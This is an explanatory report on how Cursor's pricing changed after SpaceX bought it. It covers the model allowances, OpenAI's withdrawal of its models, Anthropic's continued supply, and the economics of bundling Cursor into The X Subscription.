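In February 2026, Cursor included $20 of use in Pro, $70 in Pro+ and $400 in Ultra, and customers could still spend it on any company's models. Cursor often added a bonus. One Pro customer's included use came to $39.32 in the month from 3 January, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *The billing issue of Cursor*. In May, Cursor still listed the same amounts for Pro+ and Ultra.

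Cursor later split this allowance into two monthly pools, one for its own models and one for outside models. A customer on the forum then quoted the same three dollar amounts from the pricing page, and the reply confirmed $20 of outside use for Pro and "more on higher tiers". Another reply, in *What does this really mean?*, said that the pool for Cursor's own models was much larger but that the company did not publish the exact size of either.

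On 24 August, ten days after SpaceX completed the purchase, Cursor removed the $20 figure from its documentation, as Tech Dev Notes recorded. The old plans still include outside models, but Cursor no longer publishes the amount. The calculations below use $20, $70 and $400, the last amounts Cursor gave.

### One coding job under both systems

In the login-page example, the developer could pick Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for long coding jobs. Cursor lists it at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, the same as Anthropic charges developers directly. Each call reads 20,000 tokens for 8 cents and writes 2,000 for 4 cents, so a job of forty calls costs $4.80. The same job costs $2.08 with Grok 4.7, which is listed at $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written.

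The prices are the same on the old and new plans, but the money comes from different places.

| Plan | Model | Cost of the job | What pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Cursor Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.80 | Monthly pool for outside models, then on-demand billing |
| Old Cursor Pro | Grok 4.7 | $2.08 | Monthly pool for Cursor's own models, then on-demand billing |
| New Premium | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.80 | Prepaid credit from the first call |
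| New Premium | Grok 4.7 | $2.08 | Weekly shared pool, then prepaid credit |

On Pro, four of these Claude repairs fit within the $20 allowance. The allowance would run out partway through the fifth, and the developer would then have to enable on-demand billing, upgrade or wait for the monthly reset. On Premium, even the first repair costs $4.80 on top of the subscription.

Caching lowers both figures. If every call after the first reads its text from the cache, the job costs about $1.86 with Opus and 91 cents with Grok. Opus is cheaper for cached text, at 20 cents per million tokens against Grok's 50, but its output costs much more. These comparisons assume that both models read and write the same number of tokens. The counts won't match exactly, because models split text differently and may take more or fewer steps.

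Claude models also vary widely in price. Without caching, the same repair would cost $12 with Claude Fable 5.1, $2.40 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 12 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5. A Premium subscriber who runs simple jobs on Haiku could use Claude every day for a few dollars a month. Someone who uses Fable for everything would have spent more than the $30 subscription price after three repairs.

### Three monthly bills

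The next table shows the monthly bill, before tax, for developers who use $0, $20 or $400 of Claude at list price. A login repair with Opus costs $4.80, so $20 pays for about four and $400 for about 83. The figures hold if the developers' use of Grok and Composer stays within the included amount and customers on the old plans have enabled on-demand billing.

| Claude use per month | Old Pro | Old Pro+ | Old Ultra | New Premium |
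|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | $60 | $200 | $30 |
| $20 | $20 | $60 | $200 | $50 |
| $400 | $400 | $390 | $200 | $430 |

Pro is cheaper than Premium at every level of Claude use. The gap is $10 for someone who never uses Claude and grows to $30 as their use reaches $20. It stays at $30 beyond that because Pro includes only the first $20 of use.

Heavy users lose much more. The developer with $400 of Claude use a month would pay $200 on the old Ultra plan and $430 on Premium, a difference of $2,760 a year. The new Ultra would cost $600 a month, because the subscription is still $200 but no longer includes any Claude use. Among the old plans, Pro is the cheapest for up to $60 of Claude use a month, Pro+ for $60 to $210, and Ultra above that.

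Premium can still be the better buy for someone who uses its other features. A developer who pays for both Cursor Pro and SuperGrok spends $50 a month. Premium costs the same as those two plans together if the developer uses $20 or more of Claude, and less if they use less Claude. Premium can also save money for a developer who regularly runs out of Grok on Pro, but with at least $20 of Claude use, the larger pool would have to replace more than $30 a month of on-demand Grok use, or about 14 login repairs.

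Only existing customers have this choice. For new ones, only the last column applies.

### Complaints about the older allowances

Many customers were unhappy with the old allowances despite their high nominal value. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), published on 7 October, five days before the launch, collected complaints from Reddit about several coding plans. A Cursor customer on the $20 plan warned that others would use up a month's allowance in half a day. A Cursor Ultra customer reported that one small job with Opus 5.5, reordering some screens and running tests, had used about 21% of the monthly quota.

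That second complaint is hard to reconcile with a $400 allowance. At 21%, the job would have used $84, enough for 17 login repairs with Opus even without caching. Either the agent did far more work than the customer realised, perhaps through subagents, or the quota was by then well below $400. TokenPlans cautions that it collects the opinions of the most vocal users, not average ones. But it found the same pattern at other companies, where people complained most about plans with a dollar allowance that expensive models use up at API rates.

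Customers had also lost the easiest way to see where their allowance went, because Cursor's usage page now showed tokens instead of dollars. Bingojr (2026) complained about this on 31 July in *Usage Page $$ to Token Amount?*. Others joined in the same day, including a customer whose team had spent $30,000 in the current billing period and could no longer see which models it had gone on. A Cursor employee replied that the change was deliberate, because the dollar amounts on individual plans had often been higher than the price of the plan, which confused people.

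The new plan has no Claude allowance, so subscribers are no longer surprised by one running out. They pay for all their Claude use, and their billing page shows what their credit was spent on, which gives them some record of what Claude costs them.

### The incentive to choose Grok

A Premium subscriber who still has half of the week's pool left on Thursday can repair another login page with Grok at no extra charge, but using Claude Sonnet 5.5 adds $2.40 to the bill.

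At list prices, Sonnet costs $2.40 and Grok $2.08, or 93 and 91 cents with full caching at Cursor's rates. Once the subscriber's pool runs out, both models draw on the same prepaid credit, and the difference falls to 32 cents or less. The subscriber's reason to prefer Grok is therefore almost entirely that they have already paid for it. The weekly reset adds to this reason, because any unused Grok use is lost.

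The incentive is weaker for people who use the whole pool every week, because each Grok job leaves them with one fewer later in the week. It is also weaker for professionals. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, $2.40 buys less than three minutes of it, so Sonnet is worth the price if it saves three minutes of checking or avoids a second attempt. A student or hobbyist is more likely to use the included model and accept that it may need a second attempt.

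Cursor's older plans also encouraged customers to use Grok and Composer over outside models, but less strongly. They included a pool of usage for each group at no extra charge, and the pool for Grok and Composer was larger. A Pro customer could try Claude on a difficult job each week without thinking about the price, whereas a Premium customer has to buy credit before finding out whether Claude is any better.

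Auto, which draws on the pool, is only a partial exception, because a subscriber who specifically wants Claude can't choose it there.

### Whether cost explains the rule

The main argument for charging separately for outside models is that Cursor has to pay their developers for the tokens customers use, such as Anthropic for Claude. An old Ultra customer who used the full allowance on Claude got $400 of use for $200, so Cursor lost money on that customer unless it had a discount of at least half. Such heavy use was not rare among Ultra's intended customers. In February, Cursor put people who ran several agents or automations at "often $200+" a month.

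The problem also predates SpaceX's ownership. Until June 2025, Cursor Pro allowed 500 requests a month to outside models, and a request to Claude Sonnet counted as two. Cursor then limited computing use instead of the number of requests. *5th July 2025* (Willison, 2025) recounts Cursor's explanation that newer models could use more tokens on longer tasks and that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as others. A flat price per request no longer worked when a request could be anything from a short question to an hour of work by an agent.

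Start, Cursor's plan for India, is the best available evidence that Cursor's own models are cheaper to provide. It launched in late July 2026 with "generous access" to Grok 4.5 and Composer only, at about $7 a month, roughly a third of the price of Pro. *Cursor's $7 India plan runs on its own AI models* (Popa, 2026) reports that Simon Green, who runs Cursor's business in Asia-Pacific and Japan, said the plan was sustainable and not a loss leader.

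Cursor probably would not have tried this in India if its own models were expensive to run. It had more than 3 million users there, and they made more agent requests per developer than users anywhere else. Start even included cloud agents, which The X Subscription reserves for the $30 tier.

Green's statement, however, is a company's description of its own product, without supporting accounts. Cursor did not say how much use "generous" meant, and Start customers could not buy more after reaching the limit, which capped what each could cost Cursor. The price also reflected what Indian developers could afford. Start makes it plausible that Cursor can sell Grok and Composer cheaply, but it doesn't show how much cheaper they are to run than Claude is to buy.

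The argument against the rule is that Cursor used to be neutral between models and now favours its owner's. The higher cost of outside models doesn't fully justify the rule, because SpaceXSI could have let subscribers spend the shared pool on any model at list price, as Cursor's own plans did at the start of 2026. The pool would probably have been smaller, since a dollar of Claude use costs Cursor more to provide than a dollar of Grok use. SpaceXSI chose a larger pool that works only with its own models, which suits people who were going to use Grok anyway and is worse for everyone else.

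Plus subscribers can't use Claude in Cursor even if they pay Anthropic themselves. This restriction is especially hard to explain by cost, because Cursor would have no model bill for those requests, only the small expense of passing them on. It makes more sense as a reason to upgrade to Premium, since $8 subscribers can select only Grok and Composer.

On the more expensive tiers, individual subscribers pay Anthropic's list price for Claude, with no markup, and Cursor still offers the newest Claude models. This pricing makes Claude more expensive relative to Grok but doesn't reduce its quality.

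### Using an own API key

Subscribers on Premium and above can avoid top-ups by opening a developer account with Anthropic, creating an API key (a personal access code) and pasting it into Cursor's settings. Anthropic then bills them directly for requests made with that key. On individual plans, these requests use neither the weekly pool nor the prepaid credit, according to Cursor's *Bring your own API key*.

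Using your own key rarely saves money. The developer who uses $400 of Claude would still pay $430, with $30 going to SpaceXSI and $400 to Anthropic. A key makes more sense for a company that has negotiated a discount with Anthropic or already buys Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which Cursor also supports. Teams and Enterprise customers pay Cursor's surcharge on most models even with their own key. The surcharge is 22 cents for the login repair with Opus.

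Keys work only for chat models in the editor. Tab completion, which suggests the next lines as the developer types, still uses Cursor's own models. Cloud agents, automations and Cursor's command-line tool don't accept keys at all. A reply in the forum thread *Why is BYOK not available on cloud agents* ("BYOK" is short for "bring your own key") explained that Cursor does not store customers' keys, so the editor has to attach the key to every request. A cloud agent may keep working for hours after the developer has closed the editor, and the key can't be supplied during that time. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) also lists Auto and Cursor's tools for building other software among the functions that an OpenAI key does not cover.

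A Premium subscriber who wants Claude to work overnight in the cloud therefore needs top-ups. Privacy can be another reason to prefer top-ups to the subscriber's own key. Cursor has agreements under which model makers do not keep customers' data, but these don't apply to requests made with that key. The key and the code still pass through Cursor's servers, because Cursor assembles the final request there.

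Both routes charge by the token, so neither gives a developer a predictable monthly bill for Claude. *More on Cursor* (Reece, 2026) argued for a third option, a flat-rate plan from a model maker that customers could use in any code editor. OpenAI's $20 subscription already worked in Apple's editor, Xcode, but using OpenAI's models in Cursor meant paying either through Cursor or by the token with one's own key. OpenAI had just announced that it would end the option to pay through Cursor.

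## OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor and Anthropic's continued supply

Cursor can sell access to GPT, Claude and Gemini only while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree to supply them, and all three companies compete with SpaceXSI. OpenAI gave notice of its withdrawal two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. Anthropic promised more capacity the same day, and Cursor still lists Google's newer models.

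A subscriber who buys $50 of credit to use outside models therefore depends on contracts between other companies. If one supplier leaves, the subscriber could lose the model they bought the credit for, but they can still spend it on other models and extra Grok use.

Cursor is less likely to lose access to some of the cheaper outside models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the files needed to run its models, so Cursor could host one without DeepSeek's continued help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release their leading models this way.

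### OpenAI's notice of 28 August

OpenAI told SpaceX on Friday 28 August 2026 that it intended to end the contract, and explained why in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Some reports, including Constantin's, date the announcement to Saturday. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed to shut off access on 12 November, which it said gave the longest notice the contract allowed.

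That date was 76 days after the notice and exactly 90 days after the purchase closed. A 90-day limit in the contract would explain the timing, but OpenAI has not published the clause.

Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI models until the shutoff but get no new ones. This mattered within days because OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra. On 4 September, GitHub made Astra available in Copilot, a rival coding assistant owned by Microsoft (GitHub, 2026). In GitHub's own tests, Astra did better on long coding tasks than earlier OpenAI models and needed fewer steps.

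OpenAI said it withdrew because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the network. It also cited Musk's testimony earlier in 2026 about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In that testimony, Musk admitted that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added that xAI's own terms were similar to the ones xAI had violated.

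Musk's testimony is the stronger evidence because he gave it under oath and against his own company's interest, while OpenAI was a party to the dispute over the broken Twitter contract. Neither episode involved misconduct by Cursor, and OpenAI praised Cursor's team, which it had worked with for nearly four years.

Distillation is a more practical worry now that Cursor trains Grok jointly with the company that used to be xAI, because answers from OpenAI's models pass through Cursor's servers. OpenAI did not make this argument in its notice, and it did not accuse Cursor of training on its models' answers.

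OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave, because it sells a competing coding agent, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive tool. Distrust of Musk and a wish to promote Codex would each explain the decision, so it cannot show on its own which mattered more.

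The alternatives OpenAI offered fit both explanations. On its help page, OpenAI explains how developers can keep using its models in Cursor with their own API keys. Those requests still pass through Cursor's servers, so the risk of copying remains. But each developer then has an account with OpenAI, which can cut off one customer without affecting the rest. OpenAI also gets the direct customer relationship that Cursor used to have.

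Another alternative is the Codex extension, which runs inside Cursor and accepts a ChatGPT subscription. It comes close to the flat-rate plan Reece wanted, but Codex is a separate agent with its own panel, so it doesn't let Cursor's own agent, Tab completion or cloud agents use OpenAI's models. Companies that already buy OpenAI's models through Amazon or Microsoft can connect those accounts to Cursor, with the same limits as using their own API key.

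### Musk's and Truell's replies

Musk replied on X that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). He had lost a $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI earlier in the year, when a jury found he had filed it too late.

Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who is now an executive at SpaceX, was more conciliatory. He had customers to reassure, including some who used GPT every day, and he said Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue.

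He also said that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* concluded that Cursor depended on OpenAI far less than the headlines suggested. Constantin also thought OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed, because Grok 4.5 was already available on every Cursor plan.

### What the 5% leaves out

Reports describe Truell's figure as a share of "model traffic" or "user traffic", which could mean tokens, requests or people. It is therefore unclear whether 5% of developers lose their main tool or all developers lose one that they use for one job in twenty and can probably replace. Tab completion also sends requests while the developer types, so if Truell counted those, OpenAI's share of the jobs for which people chose a model was higher than 5%.

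MindStudio, a software vendor, argued that an expensive model's share of customer spending can be much larger than its share of the tokens customers use.

At Cursor's prices, OpenAI's share of spending could be very different from its share of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable OpenAI model on Cursor's list, costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, eight times as much as Composer 2.5. If 5% of all tokens went to Sol and the rest to Composer, Sol would account for about 30% of spending at list prices, without caching. If the 5% went to GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, the share would be about 2%. Cursor's customers also use Grok and Claude, which cost more than Composer, so OpenAI's true share is probably well below 30%.

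Truell's figure describes use in late August, before GPT-6 Astra came out, so it could not include demand for that model, which Cursor's customers never got. The figure also reflected Cursor's prices, since the older plans already included more use of Grok and Composer than of outside models.

OpenAI's models also matter to Cursor Router, which chooses a model for each request from a Teams or Enterprise customer. Cursor's *Available models* recommends that companies leave both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 available to the router. Blocking one makes its choices worse, and blocking both turns it off. The router normally hides which model it chose, so some people may use GPT without knowing it.

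If Cursor lost GPT-5.5 and changed nothing else, the router would stop working for any company that blocked Claude Opus 5. Cursor could avoid this by approving another model, and it says the selection changes over time. Still, a supplier can be hard to replace even if it handles only 5% of traffic.

### What happened on and after 12 November

Public sources don't establish whether OpenAI's contract with Cursor ended on 12 November. On its help page in early September, OpenAI described the date as proposed and said that Cursor could end access sooner. OpenAI promised to announce the official date once both companies had confirmed it, but appears not to have done so.

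Cursor's documentation suggests that access continued for at least two more weeks:

| Date | What Cursor's documentation listed |
|---|---|
| 12 November | OpenAI among its suppliers, with GPT-5.6 Sol suggested for complex tasks |
| 23 November | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, plus older GPT models |
| 24 November | GPT-5.6 Luna, paid for with prepaid credit |
| 27 November | OpenAI among its suppliers, with prices matching all three GPT-5.6 models |

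The entry for 24 November comes from Cursor's *GPT-5.6 Luna*.

Cursor's price list may have been out of date. On 23 November, it still described Sol's price as a promotion running through 21 November. But Cursor was maintaining the list, and by 27 November it had changed other prices while leaving those for GPT-5.6 alone. It would be odd for Cursor to update the list twice after the shutoff and keep three models that customers could no longer select.

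Cursor therefore most likely still had access in late November. The two companies may have agreed to an extension, or Cursor may have got the models another way, such as through a cloud provider. The last position OpenAI confirmed is its proposal to end access on 12 November.

The ban on new models is easier to check. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra as available to developers, but Cursor listed none of them on 23 November. Its newest OpenAI models were the GPT-5.6 family, which it had added in July. The OpenAI models in Cursor are therefore falling behind those OpenAI sells elsewhere, even if the older ones stay.

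A Premium subscriber who wants OpenAI's newest models has little reason to buy Cursor credit for them. Their own OpenAI API key may give them access to more models, because OpenAI says the available models depend on the developer's OpenAI account.

### Anthropic as supplier, customer and competitor

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's notice within hours. Co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor, according to Shah and Kalia. Developers who gave up GPT were likely to move to Claude, and the extra capacity would help Anthropic serve them without limiting requests or slowing responses. Brown's reported statement did not include how much capacity Anthropic would add or how long it would keep supplying Cursor.

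Anthropic has a partnership with SpaceX and reportedly rents computing capacity from it. SpaceX also buys access to Claude through Cursor and competes with Anthropic through Grok. If a Premium subscriber spends $4.80 repairing the login page with Claude Opus 5.5, Cursor collects the money and has to pay Anthropic for the model. Anthropic, in turn, pays SpaceX for computing capacity. If the subscriber chooses Grok instead, Anthropic earns nothing from the job.

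This arrangement gives both companies a reason to avoid a break. Anthropic would lose sales in Cursor and might put its access to rented computers at risk. SpaceX could lose a customer for its computing, and Cursor would lose models that many programmers prefer. Each company could also use these ties to pressure the other in a dispute. Anthropic's position becomes stronger if OpenAI leaves, because Cursor would have one fewer leading model to offer in Claude's place.

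Anthropic also has reason to fear distillation, but it still offers its most expensive models through Cursor, with conditions. It stores what the agent sends to and receives from Claude Fable 5.1 to look for harmful use. Cursor says Anthropic does not train on this data. Enterprise customers, and anyone else with Cursor's privacy mode on, must approve the storage before using the model. Fable is an exception to the agreements under which model makers do not keep Cursor customers' data. If a request to Fable sets off a security check, Claude Opus answers it instead.

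These conditions mainly address dangerous use by customers. They would do less to stop SpaceX from copying Claude's answers, which is closer to OpenAI's complaint. But they show that a model maker can keep some control over a powerful model while selling it through a competitor's editor.

### Google's models in Cursor

Google does not appear to have commented publicly on SpaceX's purchase or OpenAI's withdrawal, but it has continued to supply Cursor. The list of 23 November included Gemini 4 Argon, from Google's current generation of models, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, the login repair would cost $2.40, the same as with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Gemini gives Cursor another alternative to GPT, but its supply also depends on a company that competes with Grok.

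Tom's Guide wrote that the November date could matter less than whether other major suppliers also change their terms. Cursor's model list from late November shows no sign that Anthropic or Google had followed OpenAI. But the list is little help in predicting how long either will stay, because a supplier can offer new models until the day it gives notice.

### European rules on switching services

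European law offers little help to customers affected by the shutoff. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud services to let customers move to a competitor. Constantin objects that such rules do not protect customers whose provider withdraws. If the Act covers Cursor, it might help a German software company move its data to another editor, but it would not require OpenAI to keep supplying Cursor.

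## How selling the products together can raise or lower profit

According to Kobayashi's 2005 research review, *Does Economics Provide a Reliable Guide to Regulating Commodity Bundling by Firms?*, companies usually sell products as a package because it makes them cheaper to produce, sell or buy. SpaceXSI may save money this way, for example by running one billing system instead of three. A package can also bring in more money from the same customers even if it saves nothing. Whether it does depends on how much each customer values each product and how much each customer costs to serve.

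A company can sell products only as a package, which is called pure bundling, or also sell them separately, which is called mixed bundling. New individual customers can now get Cursor only as part of The X Subscription, which is pure bundling, while existing customers can keep a separate Cursor plan.

Tying is a related practice in which a seller supplies one product only to customers who also buy another of its products. In the United States, tying by a company with monopoly power can be illegal, but Kobayashi notes that courts have generally not found package deals coercive in this way. Most economic models of bundling assume a monopoly, but SpaceXSI has strong competitors in chatbots and code editors, so it can't charge customers the most they would be willing to pay.

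### Two customers and one price

In 1963 the economist George Stigler showed that selling products as a package can raise profit when the customers who value one product highly value the other less. His example was film distributors that sold cinemas a group of films together. Bakos and Brynjolfsson credit him with the basic idea in *Bundling Information Goods*.

Suppose a company sells coding help and social features to two customers:

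| Customer | Value of coding help | Value of social features | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | $25 | $5 | $30 |
| Poster | $5 | $25 | $30 |

If the company sells the products separately, its best price is $25 for each. The programmer buys coding help, the poster buys social features, and the company takes in $50. At $5 each, both customers would buy both products, but the company would take in only $20. If it sells the products together for $30, both customers buy and it takes in $60. The extra $10 comes from the $5 that each customer would pay for the other product.

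The gain depends on how the customers' valuations differ. If one customer valued each product at $25 and the other valued each at $5, the company could make at most $50, whether it sold the products separately or together. Selling them together would also add nothing if the programmer had no interest in social features and the poster had none in coding.

*Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (Adams and Yellen, 1976) developed Stigler's idea with similar examples, which gave the impression that bundling raises profit only when customers who value one product highly value the other less. *Multiproduct Monopoly, Commodity Bundling, and Correlation of Values* (McAfee, McMillan and Whinston, 1989) proved that mixed bundling also raises profit when a customer's interest in one product is unrelated to their interest in the other.

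The proof starts with a company that already charges the most profitable separate prices and then offers a small discount to anyone who buys both products. The company loses the discount on customers who were buying both anyway. It gains sales from some customers who had bought only the coding tool and now add social features, and from others who had bought only social features and now add the coding tool. Because the separate prices were already the most profitable, one of these gains cancels the loss, and the other is extra profit.

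### When each user costs money

The $60 package assumes that serving another customer costs nothing. That is nearly true of a checkmark on X but not of AI.

Suppose each user of the coding tool costs the company c dollars a month. If the company sells the products separately, only the programmer uses the tool, and the company earns 50 − c. If it sells them as a package, both customers use the tool, and the company earns 60 − 2c. The package is more profitable only if c is below $10, because it brings in $10 more revenue but adds the cost of the poster's coding.

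The company can avoid part of this cost by also selling the social features alone for just under $25. The poster then buys only the social features and the programmer buys the package for $30, so the company earns about 55 − c.

| Cost of each coding user | Separate products | Package only | Package, or social features alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $60 | $55 |
| $4 | $46 | $52 | $51 |
| $10 | $40 | $40 | $45 |
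| $15 | $35 | $30 | $40 |

McAfee and colleagues restate Adams and Yellen's rule for setting the separate price, which is the package price minus the cost of the product left out. If coding costs the company $10 to provide, the social features would sell for $20 alone, and the company would earn as much from the poster as it would from selling the package. It can then often earn more by raising the separate price, in this case to almost $25.

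Plus comes close to this separate offer, since it is mainly for people who post and has only a small AI allowance. Programmers who don't want X have no equivalent, because the cheapest tier with full control over Cursor's settings also includes X's paid features.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson calculated how high costs can go before bundling becomes less profitable than selling products separately. In their example, the amounts customers would pay for each product are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. If that maximum is $100, a package of two products reaches that point once each product costs about $14 per customer to supply. For a very large package, the limit is about $41 per product, but it falls to 41 cents if 99% of people have no use for any given product.

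The last case seems the most relevant to Cursor because most people on X don't write software, but the calculation applies to products that cost the company money with every sale. AI costs money only when someone uses it, so a poster who never opens Cursor adds almost nothing to SpaceXSI's costs. In the example with two customers, the package would then earn 60 − c, which is $10 more than selling the products separately, whatever c is.

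The main danger is that a subscriber who pays $30 costs far more than that to serve. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* put Cursor's gross margin at about −20%, meaning Cursor spent about $1.20 serving customers for every dollar they paid. If that were still true, attracting more Cursor users with a lower-priced package would increase the losses.

Sacra's estimate probably overstates the cost of the new plan, because it dates from when Cursor's plans included some use of outside models. SpaceXSI still has to run its own models, and it can't rent a chip to another company while using it for a subscriber's code. The cost is low if the chip would otherwise sit idle and much higher if a customer such as Anthropic would pay to use it.

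### What usage limits change

Suppose that coding costs $12 per user without a limit. The package then earns $36, less than the $38 from selling the products separately. The company now introduces a limit that halves the cost to $6. The programmer values the limited tool a little less, at $22, while the poster, who hardly codes, still values it at $5.

The company now has to lower the price of the package to $27 to keep the programmer, but it earns $42. Selling the limited tool and the social features separately would earn $41, so the limit has made the package slightly more profitable. If the programmer valued the limited tool at less than $21, selling separately would again earn more.

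SpaceXSI's shared pool works in a similar way, because someone who starts coding gets no extra allowance for it. This reduces the risk of bundling, although SpaceXSI can still lose money on a tier if it makes the pool too large.

SpaceXSI charges extra for outside models such as Claude, much as cable companies do for boxing matches. Bakos and Brynjolfsson observed that a cable package might include hundreds of films but not a prize fight. A small group of viewers would pay a lot to watch the fight, so the company could earn more by selling it separately. Similarly, some programmers will pay well for Claude, while many other subscribers will never use it.

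### Four products are a small package

Bakos and Brynjolfsson mainly studied packages of hundreds or thousands of products, such as articles from an online news service. One reader may love sport and ignore the weather while another does the opposite, but across a thousand articles these differences largely average out. The seller can then predict what most people would pay for the whole collection. In one of their calculations, a seller with a package of 100 products could capture at least 79% of what all customers together would pay.

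The X Subscription has only four products, and one of them, the code editor, could be worth $100 a month to one person and nothing to another. Combining so few products does little to even out differences in how much people value the whole plan. The five tiers do more to account for these differences, because people who value AI highly tend to choose a larger allowance and pay a higher price.

A small package can reduce profit even when it costs nothing to supply. In another of Bakos and Brynjolfsson's examples, 90% of customers value a product at $10 and the rest value it at $1. Sold alone at $10, it earns an average of $9 per potential customer. Two such products sold together for $20 attract only the 81% who value both highly. The company loses the customers who wanted just one, so the average falls to $8.10 per product.

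Cursor could lose customers for the same reason. A programmer who would have paid $20 for Cursor Pro may not want to pay $30 for a plan that also includes Grok and X Premium.

### The price cut needs new customers

In the examples so far, the company charges as much as the package is worth to its customers. Schmalensee (1981), in *Commodity Bundling*, found that selling only the package apparently always left buyers in the model worse off than selling the products separately. SpaceXSI instead priced Premium at $30, the old price of SuperGrok alone. Many customers get more for the same money or less, so the company has to make up the difference elsewhere.

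Compared with the old prices, Premium brings in $20 a month less from a new customer who would have bought both SuperGrok and Cursor Pro, and $10 a month more from one who would have bought only Cursor Pro. To match its old revenue, SpaceXSI needs two of the Cursor-only customers to accept Premium for every customer who would have bought both plans. Each Cursor-only customer who declines Premium costs it another $20 a month in revenue.

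The discount makes more sense if few people would have paid full price for both. SuperGrok subscribers already had a coding tool, Grok Build, and may not have wanted to spend another $20 on Cursor. *A More General Theory of Commodity Bundling* (Armstrong, 2012) found that a company typically has more reason to discount a package when the products can partly replace each other.

The low price also fits the view in Begeek's *The X Subscription* (2026) that SpaceXSI wants more paying subscribers. Investors have a reason to watch subscriber numbers. *Top analyst* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that one stock analyst attributed 71% of SpaceX's roughly $2 trillion market value to AI in June, while Grok's adoption trailed that of OpenAI and Anthropic. An X Premium customer who moves to Plus still pays $8 but now has what SpaceXSI calls an "AI subscription", so SpaceXSI could report more AI subscribers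 without anyone paying more or using Grok more often.

### One plan from idea to audience

SpaceXSI gives a simpler reason for combining the products. It says the plan supports "the full path from thinking and creating to building and sharing". A developer could discuss an idea for an app with Grok, build it in Cursor and announce it on X.

SpaceXSI's argument is different from Stigler's. In the two-customer example, the programmer and the poster are different people, each with only a slight interest in the other product. SpaceXSI describes one person who uses everything and finds the products more useful together. Both arguments can be right, but they apply to different customers.

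The argument works well for independent developers and founders of small software companies, who often have to find their own customers. Higher placement of their replies on X could help them do that. The argument may also apply to people who "vibe code" but wouldn't call themselves programmers, such as a video maker who wants a simple website.

The case for combining the products is weaker for a bank's programmer, who has no reason to announce work code on X. The products can also work together without a shared price, since anyone could already plan with Grok, code in Cursor and post on X using three accounts. The plan adds the shared pool, a lower price for some people and one bill.

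Grok and Cursor have the clearest link, because an AI code editor needs a model. Kobayashi traces one reason for selling such products together to Antoine Cournot, a French economist who wrote in 1838. When two monopolies sell products that people use together, each sets its price too high because it ignores the sales the other loses. A single owner considers both products and can earn more by charging a lower combined price. SpaceXSI can now do this with Grok and Cursor, but X has no similar link to coding.

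### Reaching new users

Analysts explained the purchase of Cursor months before the subscription came out, mostly in terms of businesses and programmers. In April, Tunguz (2026) wrote in *A $10 Billion Call Option* that xAI had computing power and talent but lacked a way to get its products to customers, while Cursor had distribution and a coding model but not enough chips. Ashley (2026), in *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both*, added that SpaceX needed AI revenue and credibility before its stock-market listing. In June, IDC (2026) described Cursor as a way into business software development that SpaceX's AI division had been unable to build itself.

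xAI and X already had the same owner when Tunguz wrote that xAI lacked distribution. X's users were evidently not the customers it needed most.

X seems much better at getting people to try Grok than at getting them to pay for it. About a fifth of X's users were using Grok by March 2026, but the 1.9 million people who paid for a Grok plan equalled only about 0.35% of X's users. That figure understates how many people paid for access to Grok, because it leaves out those who got it through X Premium+.

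Cursor will probably be harder to sell to X users than a chatbot, because a code editor is useful only to people who want to make software. The free tier lets X users try Cursor at little cost to SpaceXSI. Even if most of X's 550 million users never open it, a small share of them could still be a large number of new programmers.

X can do less for Cursor's existing customers, because many of them must already have known about the network. The new product for them is Grok, and the plan includes a large allowance of it.

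### Keeping subscribers longer

A package can also keep customers whose needs change from month to month. *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) treats a subscription as a kind of bundle that combines a customer's use over time. Someone who codes in March and makes videos in April might cancel Cursor and subscribe to SuperGrok. With Premium, that person can use the same pool in both months, so the change gives them no reason to cancel.

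The plan makes less difference for people who stop coding for a while. Suppose a programmer has Cursor Pro for $20 and X Premium for $8. In a month without coding, they could cancel Cursor and keep X Premium for $8. On The X Subscription, they could move from Premium to Plus and also pay $8. In both cases SpaceXSI keeps the subscriber but loses most of the revenue from them.

The checkmark therefore gives people a reason to keep paying $8, but not $30. They will stay at $30 only if they value Grok, Cursor or the extra features on X enough to pay the other $22. Selling the products together can also increase the revenue SpaceXSI loses when someone cancels, because a programmer who leaves Cursor for another editor may drop paid Grok too.

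### Moving Cursor's developers to Grok

The plan's separate charge for Claude gives more support to a third motive, getting Cursor's developers to use SpaceXSI's own models. SpaceXSI would then pay less to other model makers and could learn from the developers' work. Sacra says xAI needed Cursor's large collection of developers' edits and accepted suggestions to build a competitive coding model. *SpaceX x Cursor* (Granda, 2026) puts the same view bluntly in a section headed "An admission that xAI is behind".

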